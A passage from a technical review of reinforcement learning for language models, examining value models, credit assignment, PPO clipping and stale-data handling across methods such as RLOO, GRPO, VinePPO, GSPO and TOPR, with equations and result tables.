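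Noise may not be negligible even for short responses. Plain REINFORCE keeps all the noise from differences between prompts, which Li and colleagues found to be large. GRPO's noise scale is the wrong estimate to use there, and RLOO's would be closer. Open-ended chat also allows more varied responses than a mathematics problem, and the more complex of the control tasks was noisier. However, a reward model's graded scores almost never tie, so nearly every group of responses provides some signal.

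The premise is probably roughly right for the experiments it came from. With short responses, batches of hundreds or thousands, and a baseline suited to each prompt, there probably isn't enough noise left to make heavy bootstrapping worthwhile. Extending this conclusion to small batches or to agents that run for tens of thousands of tokens would be a mistake.

Measuring the noise scale directly would take little compute. A researcher could freeze a preference-trained policy, compute gradients at two batch sizes and compare their average squared lengths, which should be proportional to 1 + ν/B. For example, if the average fell from 9 units at a batch size of 64 to 2 units at 512, ν would be 512. Finding PPO's alignment takes more work because a very large batch has to stand in for the true gradient, but 60-token responses are quick to generate. A simpler test would be to repeat the λ comparison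 in training with batches of 32 and 2,048 and the same pretrained value model. If λ = 1 gave better results at both sizes, the case against bootstrapping in preference training would be much stronger.

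## Whether value models identify which parts of a response earned the reward

RLOO and GRPO can estimate the average reward for a prompt, but a value model can also change its prediction partway through a response. The argument for keeping a value model, rather than sampling more responses, depends largely on whether its predictions follow changes in expected reward.

### When the two gradients are equal

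Suppose that the only reward is the final score r, with no discount and no KL penalty. The return G_t is then r at every token. If every token also has the same baseline b,

Σ_t (r − b) ∇log π(y_t|s_t) = (r − b) Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t) = (r − b) ∇log π(y|x)

The left side is the token-level gradient, and the right side is the REINFORCE gradient for the whole response. They are equal for every sampled response, so treating each token as an action does not by itself change the gradient.

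The KL penalty adds one difference. Let k_t be the log ratio between the policy and the reference model for token t. The whole-response method weights every token by the score minus all the penalties, R = r − β(k_1 + … + k_T). The token-level method leaves out the penalties from before token t, so

R − G_t = −β (k_1 + … + k_{t−1})

The KL penalty on the tokens before t depends only on text that the policy had already written when it chose token t. It therefore acts as a baseline, adding some noise to the gradient for token t but leaving its average unchanged. With β = 0.10, which Ahmadian and colleagues used for dialogue, an opening with a log ratio 5 higher than usual lowers the weight of every later token by 0.5.

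REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient have the same expected gradient. They differ only in their baselines and in whether they drop the earlier KL penalties.

### What the near-tie shows about partial responses

Ahmadian and colleagues report win rates 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher for REINFORCE with a running average than for vanilla policy gradient, with a standard error of about two points on each gap. They conclude that modelling partial completions is unnecessary when only full responses receive a reward.

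Training with a value model, which gives each token its own baseline, produced scores no better than training with a single stored number as the baseline. This doesn't show that all parts of a response contribute equally to the reward, or that knowing their contributions would be useless. At λ = 1, even a perfect value model can provide only limited information about how much each token contributed.

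To see why, let V(s_t) be the true expected reward given the text before token t. The contribution of token t is the change V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and the changes over a whole response add up to r − V(s_1). Given the text so far, each change averages zero, so their variances add up too. If rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the variances of the changes sum to σ². The noise in the gradient roughly follows the sum of the squared weights on the tokens:

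| Weight on token t | What it represents | Average sum of squared weights over T tokens |
|---|---|---|
| r − V(s_1) | Perfect baseline for the prompt | Tσ² |
| r − V(s_t) | Perfect value model, λ = 1 | About Tσ²/2 if all tokens matter equally |
| V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | Perfect value model, λ = 0 | σ² |

At λ = 1, even a perfect value model only halves the noise, because each token's weight still includes the randomness of every later token. But if a single token decides the outcome, the share of noise that remains equals the fraction of the response that comes before that token, so a token 90% of the way through leaves 90% of the noise. Removing nearly all of the noise requires bootstrapping.

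The value models in this comparison should still have had some advantage over the running average, which ignores the prompt as well as the response. Either they predicted poorly, or the batches were large enough that reducing noise made little difference. Ahmadian and colleagues also list as a limitation that they did not test a leave-one-out baseline for token-level actions with rewards given during the response.

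### Checking value models against sampled continuations

Researchers can estimate the true value of a partial response by having the policy finish it many times and averaging the rewards. This is easy with a language model because feeding it the partial text again restores the exact state. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this method both to test PPO's value model and to replace it. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on competition problems from MATH and grade-school problems from GSM8K, with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

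One test with DeepSeekMath on MATH compared the value model's predictions with the average reward of 256 continuations sampled from each reasoning step. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the average started low and rose to 65% during training. Another test sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value model gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about as often as chance, or one time in five. Its errors were larger at later steps, perhaps because it had memorised how solutions to the training problems usually begin.

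Yet the value models' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates good training. The two findings are compatible because a value model can explain most of the variance in rewards by predicting which problems the policy usually solves, without identifying which steps helped. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a value model assigns credit well.

VinePPO replaces the value model by sampling nine continuations at each boundary between reasoning steps and averaging their rewards. The change in this average across a step becomes the advantage of every token in that step. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

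VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, by a wider margin on the harder MATH problems. Each round took up to five times as long as PPO's with RhoMath, the smaller model, and twice as long with DeepSeekMath, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time with RhoMath and two-thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath. In a test with RhoMath, accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

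Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's improvement over PPO to better value estimates, since they left PPO's other settings unchanged. But their search over PPO's settings had selected λ = 1, where a token's weight is the final reward minus a prediction of that reward. VinePPO's weight is the difference between two value estimates, which leaves out chance variation in later steps. So VinePPO changed both the accuracy of the values and how the policy update used them. The experiment is good evidence that accurate credit for each step helps on mathematics, but it doesn't show how much PPO would gain from a better value model at λ = 1.

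VinePPO's own estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time, although each averaged only nine samples. An average of nine samples can't be that accurate when the true value is 0.5, because the closest possible averages, 4/9 and 5/9, both miss by more than 0.05. Most of the accurate estimates must therefore come from points where the policy was almost certain to succeed or fail. This is consistent with the paper's other finding that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of solving the problem.

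### Predictions that stay flat within a response

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a similar weakness, which they call value flattening, with a newer model and longer answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a verifiable reward, λ = 1, no KL penalty and up to 8,192 tokens per response. They then estimated the chance of success at 19 points in each of 64 responses by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from every point. The estimate often jumped between neighbouring points while the value model's prediction barely moved, and sometimes the prediction moved the wrong way.

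As training went on, the value model got better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. The separation test pooled responses to different problems, so part of the improvement may come from better predicting which problems are hard.

They propose two causes. One is that at λ = 1 every position in a response has the same training target, the final reward R. If v_t is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response, the value loss splits into

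(1/T) Σ_t (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ_t (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't make flat predictions optimal, because the squared error over many responses is lowest when each v_t equals the average reward of all the responses that pass through that state, and this average changes from token to token. The penalty still matters in practice because the same long partial response hardly ever appears twice in training, so the value model has to learn from one noisy outcome per state.

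The other proposed cause is that neighbouring positions share almost all their text, so they produce nearly identical gradients. Training on every token then repeats much the same update many times and pulls neighbouring predictions together.

The proposed remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, and also at 95% in responses of at least 6,144 tokens. It leaves the policy update unchanged. This reduced the value model's squared error, measured against sampled continuations, by 36%, 11% and 21% at the first three positions, respectively. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

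| Benchmarks | Model | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| General reasoning | Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain over PPO in mathematics was 8 points with the smaller model and 2 points with the larger one. PPO had done worse than GRPO with the smaller model, so there was more room to improve on it.

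Other tests cast doubt on the explanation. Training the value model at three random positions gave the smaller model 36.6% on mathematics, slightly below ordinary PPO. Either proposed cause should have improved accuracy here, because random positions also limit the penalty to three predictions and are usually far apart in a response of thousands of tokens. Leaving out the extra position near the end lowered accuracy only from 45.6% to 44.1%, but raised the repetition rate from 1% to 18%. Sparse training of the value model clearly helped in these runs, but it is less certain why.

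At λ = 1, value predictions that are nearly constant within each response do no harm to training except to leave in noise that a better value model would remove. A value model that makes such predictions does roughly the same job as RLOO's baseline but requires training another large network. That would help explain why PPO at λ = 1 and methods without a value model so often get similar results.

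### Value models that reason before they predict

An ordinary value model makes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this may be too little computation to judge whether a partial solution will succeed. They cite theoretical work that constructs decision problems whose values no transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass, if a widely believed assumption in complexity theory holds. That work doesn't show that the value functions in language model training are this hard to compute.

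One generative value model writes a short analysis of the partial solution, then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. It was trained with REINFORCE, using a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the actual result and v is the rating divided by 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because the value of an unfinished solution depends on which model will finish it. The trained 8-billion-parameter value model had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, a much stronger model that was given the same prompt but no training for the task.

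Shan and colleagues compared the two kinds of value model by training both to predict the success of a frozen Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They took the average success across 16 continuations as the true value at each of 14,190 points. Ordinary value models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters all had similar errors, and their results varied widely across ten random seeds. Generative value models had lower errors at every size and improved with size.

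They also tested using the average reward of eight responses as the prediction at every point in a solution. This is essentially GRPO's baseline, and they judged it not accurate enough.

| Test | Ordinary value model | Generative value model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, DeepScaleR | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Mean squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Mean squared error, GPQA science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 |
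| Picks the best of 2 next segments (chance: 50%) | 60% | 71% |
| Picks the best of 4 (chance: 25%) | 39% | 49% |
| Picks the best of 8 (chance: 12.5%) | 20% | 33% |

The ordinary value model did better than chance at picking the next segment, so it captured some differences within a response. But neither kind of value model was precise. A mean squared error of 0.053 corresponds to a typical error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, although sampling error in the reference values accounts for up to 0.016 of the 0.053.

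The more accurate value model slightly improved the policy. Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a verifiable reward for 200 rounds of 1,024 responses each, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.96 | 3 |
| RLOO | 49.93 | 1 |
| PPO with a pretrained value model | 50.85 | 3 |
| PPO with a generative value model | 51.90 | 1 |

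The three runs of PPO with an ordinary pretrained value model ranged from 50.39 to 51.23, so a one-point lead from a single run is suggestive at best. The researchers estimated that the generative version also needed 2.1 times as much computation per round as PPO, and about 4.5 times as much as GRPO in total. They compared the methods after equal numbers of rounds, although GRPO could have used that extra computation for larger batches.

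Setting λ = 1 also limited what the generative value model could contribute. In one example, its prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. If the final reward is 0, tokens in the faulty step get a weight of −0.6 before normalisation, and later tokens get −0.1. But a correct step just before the mistake, where the prediction was also 0.6, gets −0.6 too. The policy update therefore penalises both steps equally, even though the value model located the error.

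### Larger actions and divided scores in preference training

These measurements of value models all used verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics, and the evidence from preference rewards is less direct. In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) grouped neighbouring tokens into "macro actions" and had PPO compute one value, one advantage and one clipping ratio for each group. This is ordinary PPO when each group is a single token, and it approaches RLOO when one group contains the whole response. They tried dividing the text by phrase boundaries or by its predictability, but fixed-length groups worked best. This suggests that the benefit of grouping didn't come from following the structure of the language.

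They trained Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. With preference rewards, they report improvements over PPO of up to 30% on Reddit summaries, 18% on dialogue and 8% on question answering, and they report matching PPO's reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast. GPT-4 and human judges each compared responses to 50 prompts per task, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

Chai and colleagues attribute the gains from macro actions to easier credit assignment over a shorter sequence of decisions. But grouping tokens also reduces bootstrapping, because λ applies once per group instead of once per token. In a 60-token summary with λ = 0.95, grouping the tokens in fives raises the final reward's weight in the first advantage from 0.05 to 0.95^11 = 0.57. Raising λ to 0.99 in ordinary PPO would have nearly the same effect, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that a higher λ increased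 the reward in dialogue training. The gains could therefore mean that the PPO baseline bootstrapped too much, which would be evidence against bootstrapping rather than for finer credit assignment.

Reward redistribution takes the opposite approach and gives PPO a more detailed reward. It divides the reward model's score r into one share per token, so that r_1 + … + r_T = r. At λ = 1, the return for token t then leaves out the shares of earlier tokens. If each share depends only on the text up to its own token, the omitted shares act as another baseline, so they can be left out without biasing the policy gradient, as with the KL penalties on earlier tokens.

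If the method uses the whole response to divide the score, the gradient can become biased. Suppose a false statement in the last sentence lowers the first sentence's share. The tokens in the last sentence don't receive that share, so they miss part of the penalty for the false statement. When λ is below 1, dividing the score can also make PPO rely less on the value model, because it can place some observed reward near each token.

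A separate model that scores each step is riskier than a value model used only as a baseline, which doesn't change the training objective. Shan and colleagues warn that rewards from a step-scoring model change what the policy is trained to maximise, and that the policy can learn to exploit errors in those rewards.

### Why credit matters less in a short reply

Exact credit reduces the sum of squared weights from Tσ² to σ², so the possible reduction in noise grows with the length of the response. Less noise helps only if noise was limiting the updates in the first place. The earlier example with invented numbers had a noise scale of 4,000 for a 1,000-token answer. If the noise scale is proportional to length, the expected cosine between an unbiased whole-response gradient and the true gradient is:

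| Response length in tokens | Batch of 128 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 40,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

With 60-token replies and a batch of 2,048, the update already points in nearly the right direction, so even perfect credit assignment could improve it very little. A value model that could find the decisive steps would help much more with a 4,000-token proof or a 40,000-token agent run, where most of each update is noise. The Llama dialogue runs of Ahmadian and colleagues used replies of about 60 tokens and a batch of 2,048, so they were poorly suited to detecting the benefits of credit assignment.

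The kind of reward may matter too. When a proof fails at one step, weighting all its tokens equally penalises many correct ones. People often judge a short reply by qualities spread through the whole text, such as its tone or level of detail, so there may be no decisive token, though one false statement can ruin a short reply.

Better credit assignment can help even when responses aren't very long. The responses in the VinePPO experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, but each gradient step used only 64 responses. Preference training can also involve longer replies, such as those of the 70-billion-parameter chat model that Wang and colleagues trained with RLOO, which averaged about 2,200 characters, or roughly 500 tokens. The near-tie between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient came from much shorter replies, so it is weak evidence that better credit assignment wouldn't help at that length.

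## Whether clipping is needed

PPO's clipping and value model can each be used without the other. GRPO keeps clipping but drops the value model, while vanilla policy gradient uses a value model without clipping. Whether clipping matters depends mostly on how much the policy has changed since it generated the text it is training on.

### The first step on a fresh batch

Without clipping, PPO's objective for one token is the probability ratio times the advantage, ρ_t A_t. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

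∇(ρ_t A_t) = ρ_t A_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

Before the first update on a batch, the policy hasn't changed since it generated the text, so ρ_t = 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. If training takes only one step per batch before generating new text, this is true of every step.

On later steps the ratios move away from 1. Suppose a token's ratio is 1.3 and the limit ε is 0.2:

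| Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | PPO takes the smaller | Weight on ∇log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2, a constant | 0 |
| −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

If the advantage is negative, the token keeps its gradient, with 30% extra weight, and clipping does not limit that weight. With an advantage of −1, a ratio of 10 would give a weight of −10. Wei and colleagues prevented weights this large by capping the ratio at 5.

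### The test in *Back to Basics*

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on dialogue with a preference reward, with and without clipping, and found that removing clipping did not lower the reward during training. They then set λ to 1 and removed the ratio as well, which turns PPO into vanilla policy gradient. The reward was, if anything, slightly higher, but they had also switched off clipping of the value loss, which may account for some of the gain.

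With two gradient steps per batch, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average for every combination of dataset and model, which supports the premise that the policy moves slowly. The first step can't trigger clipping, so if the average covers both steps, the share on the second could be nearly 10%, which is still small. The learning rate of one millionth also kept each step short.

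This is good evidence about training on data that is at most one update old, but it is little evidence about data that is ten updates old. The comparison also uses training reward on one task, not win rates.

### Many updates per batch

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested much older data, mostly with preference rewards. They trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round the policy generated N minibatches of 512 summaries, then took one gradient step on each, so the data went from fresh at the first step to N − 1 updates old at the last. Every run had 256 steps in total.

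PPO's win rate fell as N rose from 1 to 64, but N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results, which fits what Ahmadian and colleagues found with two steps. At every N, PPO's runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against distance from the starting model, so stale data mainly slowed PPO down. Clipping didn't prevent the slowdown and may have contributed to it, because tokens past the limits stop supplying a gradient.

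PPO was the best method on fresh data. As N rose to 16, both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance, and online DPO lost the least. In online DPO, the policy writes two responses, the reward model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is applied to the pair. It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Fine-tuning on the better of two responses did not maintain its performance as N rose, so sampling two responses doesn't explain online DPO's advantage by itself. Larger policies were also less affected. With 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO at N = 64 came close to its best result.

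The RLOO in that comparison used a ratio for the whole response and PPO's clipping. Noukhovitch and colleagues also ran a version with neither, which has the plain RLOO gradient. At N = 16 its performance fell to zero, although the model had won about 25% of comparisons before any reinforcement learning. The clipped version stayed fairly robust. This is the clearest evidence with a preference reward that REINFORCE-style training sometimes needs protection from stale data. The experiment added the ratio and the clipping together, so it can't show which mattered more.

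### Asynchronous training

In synchronous training, text generation and policy updates take turns, so the GPUs assigned to one sit idle during the other. Asynchronous training runs both at once, with an earlier copy of the policy generating the next batch while the trainer updates the policy on the current one.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried this with a lag of one update, the same lag as the second gradient step in the Ahmadian experiments. They trained a chat model from Llama 3.1 8B, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4o's preferences, and had GPT-4o compare the chat model's answers with human-written ones.

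| Method | Win rate | Average length in tokens | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.8 | 198 | – |
| PPO, synchronous | 53.0 | 220 | 507 |
| PPO, asynchronous | 52.6 | 229 | 446 |
| Online DPO, synchronous | 57.2 | 286 | 213 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2 | 291 | 154 |

One update of lag barely reduced quality. The time saved was 12% for PPO and 28% for online DPO. The paper's headline figure of 38% comes from a second table, which gives different times for the online DPO runs. Online DPO's higher win rate may be partly due to its longer answers, since the two methods reached similar reward model scores.

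Longer lags are more common in reasoning and agent training, where rewards are verifiable. Lambert points out that one answer can take far longer to generate than the rest of its batch. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO makes the wait worse because it can't compute an advantage until every response in the group is finished, and the finished ones go stale while they wait.

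Reports conflict on how much lag is harmful. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes stable training with ordinary on-policy losses when the generating copy is refreshed every one to four updates. In *Part II* (2025), which covers the ROLL Flash training system, GRPO matched synchronous training on mathematics at "async ratios" of 2 and 8. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), an off-policy version of GRPO did as well as the on-policy version with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. But GRPO normally includes clipping, so its success at these lags doesn't show that clipping can be removed.

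Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that REINFORCE and GRPO both suffer when the lag is long, because a few stale responses get huge ratios and dominate the update. They track this with the effective sample size, whose usual formula for weights w_i is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If 99 responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 4, so the batch of 100 is hardly better than a batch of four. One method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed for stale data, without a value model. Training with this method was reportedly stable on data 128 steps old.

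Asynchronous systems can avoid stale data. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training while keeping every update strictly on-policy, so the case for dropping clipping could still apply there.

### When two programs disagree about probabilities

When the generation and training programs compute slightly different probabilities, as in Hugging Face's RLOO runs, the ratio isn't exactly 1 even on the first step. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, say the usual remedy is to recompute the old probabilities with the training program. This restores a ratio of 1, but the tokens still came from the generation program's slightly different distribution.

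When the ratio covers a whole response, the error grows with the response's length. Suppose the two programs disagree by a random 1% on each token. The typical error in the ratio is then about 8% over 60 tokens and a factor of about 1.9 over 4,000 tokens, which is far outside a clipping limit of 0.2.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, have a related problem. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks used for the same response were different. Token ratios can therefore vary widely after one small update, which undermines the assumption that the policy changes slowly. GRPO trained this model properly only when the team reused the old policy's choice of subnetworks to compute the ratios.

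### Handling stale data without a value model

Three methods replace PPO's token-by-token clipping with other rules. None needs a value model, and the results below all come from training with verifiable rewards.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), the method of Zheng and colleagues, gives each response one ratio and clips whole responses:

s = ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/T)

T is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Swings in individual ratios largely cancel out in this average. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and four minibatches per batch, GSPO scored higher than GRPO on mathematics and programming for the same compute, and didn't need the stored subnetwork choices. It also clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, so a high clipped share isn't in itself a sign of failure.

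GSPO's clipping limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. Weights this close to 1 barely correct for stale data, so GSPO is closer to plain REINFORCE with a rule for discarding responses whose probability has changed too much. An upper limit of 1.0004 lets the probability of a 1,000-token response rise by 49%, but that of a 60-token reply by only 2.4%, so short chat replies would probably need wider limits.

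CISPO, which comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), also keeps a ratio for every token. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), it clips the importance weight itself, whereas PPO clips the objective, which makes the gradient vanish for clipped tokens. In the earlier example, with a ratio of 1.3 and a positive advantage, PPO gives the token no weight, while CISPO with a cap of 1.2 would give it a weight of 1.2. With a negative advantage, the cap would change the weight from −1.3 to −1.2, and a ratio of 10 would also give −1.2. Every token continues to contribute, and no single token can dominate through a huge ratio. Capping the ratio introduces some bias, because a capped ratio no longer corrects fully for the age of the data.

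*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) attributes plain REINFORCE's problems to bad responses in old data. When the policy trains on its own fresh text, a bad response stops appearing once it becomes unlikely, but a stored batch still contains it, and each update on it pushes its probability further towards zero, without limit. The paper's method, TOPR, multiplies a bad response's weight by the ratio for the whole response, capped at 1, so a bad response that is now a hundred times less likely counts for a hundredth as much. Good responses keep their full weight however unlikely they are. When Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics with increasingly stale data, plain REINFORCE lost accuracy, PPO stopped improving and TOPR kept improving, with no KL penalty.

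Stale data also changes what a baseline does. The proof that a baseline is harmless assumes that the responses come from the current policy. If they come from an older policy μ, subtracting a constant b adds this to the expected gradient:

−b Σ_y μ(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)

This is zero when μ = π, but generally not otherwise. Le Roux and colleagues show that a positive b pushes the policy away from the one that generated the data, and a negative b pulls it back toward that policy. The baseline also determines which responses count as bad. That would matter a great deal for TOPR with preference rewards, because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

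These methods suggest that stale data need not do much harm if the update accounts for it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) likewise reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and used samples more efficiently.

### Which training set-ups can drop clipping

Clipping and the ratio have no effect when training takes one gradient step per fresh batch and the generation and training programs compute nearly the same probabilities, so both can be removed. Evidence from preference training also favours removing them with two steps per batch at a low learning rate. Much ordinary preference training meets these conditions, with short replies, a model without expert subnetworks, and new text every step or two. Asynchronous training with a lag of one update uses text that is no more out of date, so clipping is probably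 unnecessary there too, though the asynchronous PPO runs didn't test removing it.

Plain RLOO collapsed at N = 16. The safe limit for that task is between 2 and 16 minibatches, and it would change with the learning rate. A short trial without clipping is a better guide to whether clipping is needed than the fraction of ratios clipped in a normal run, because clipping itself limits how far the ratios move from 1. If nearly all the ratios in the trial stay between 0.8 and 1.2, clipping would make little difference.

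Training needs some protection when answers are long, the model is a mixture of experts, or the data is many updates old. PPO's clipping is the most familiar kind, but training with it stopped making progress on very stale data in the TOPR experiment, and token-level clipping did worse than GSPO's sequence-level clipping on the mixture-of-experts model.
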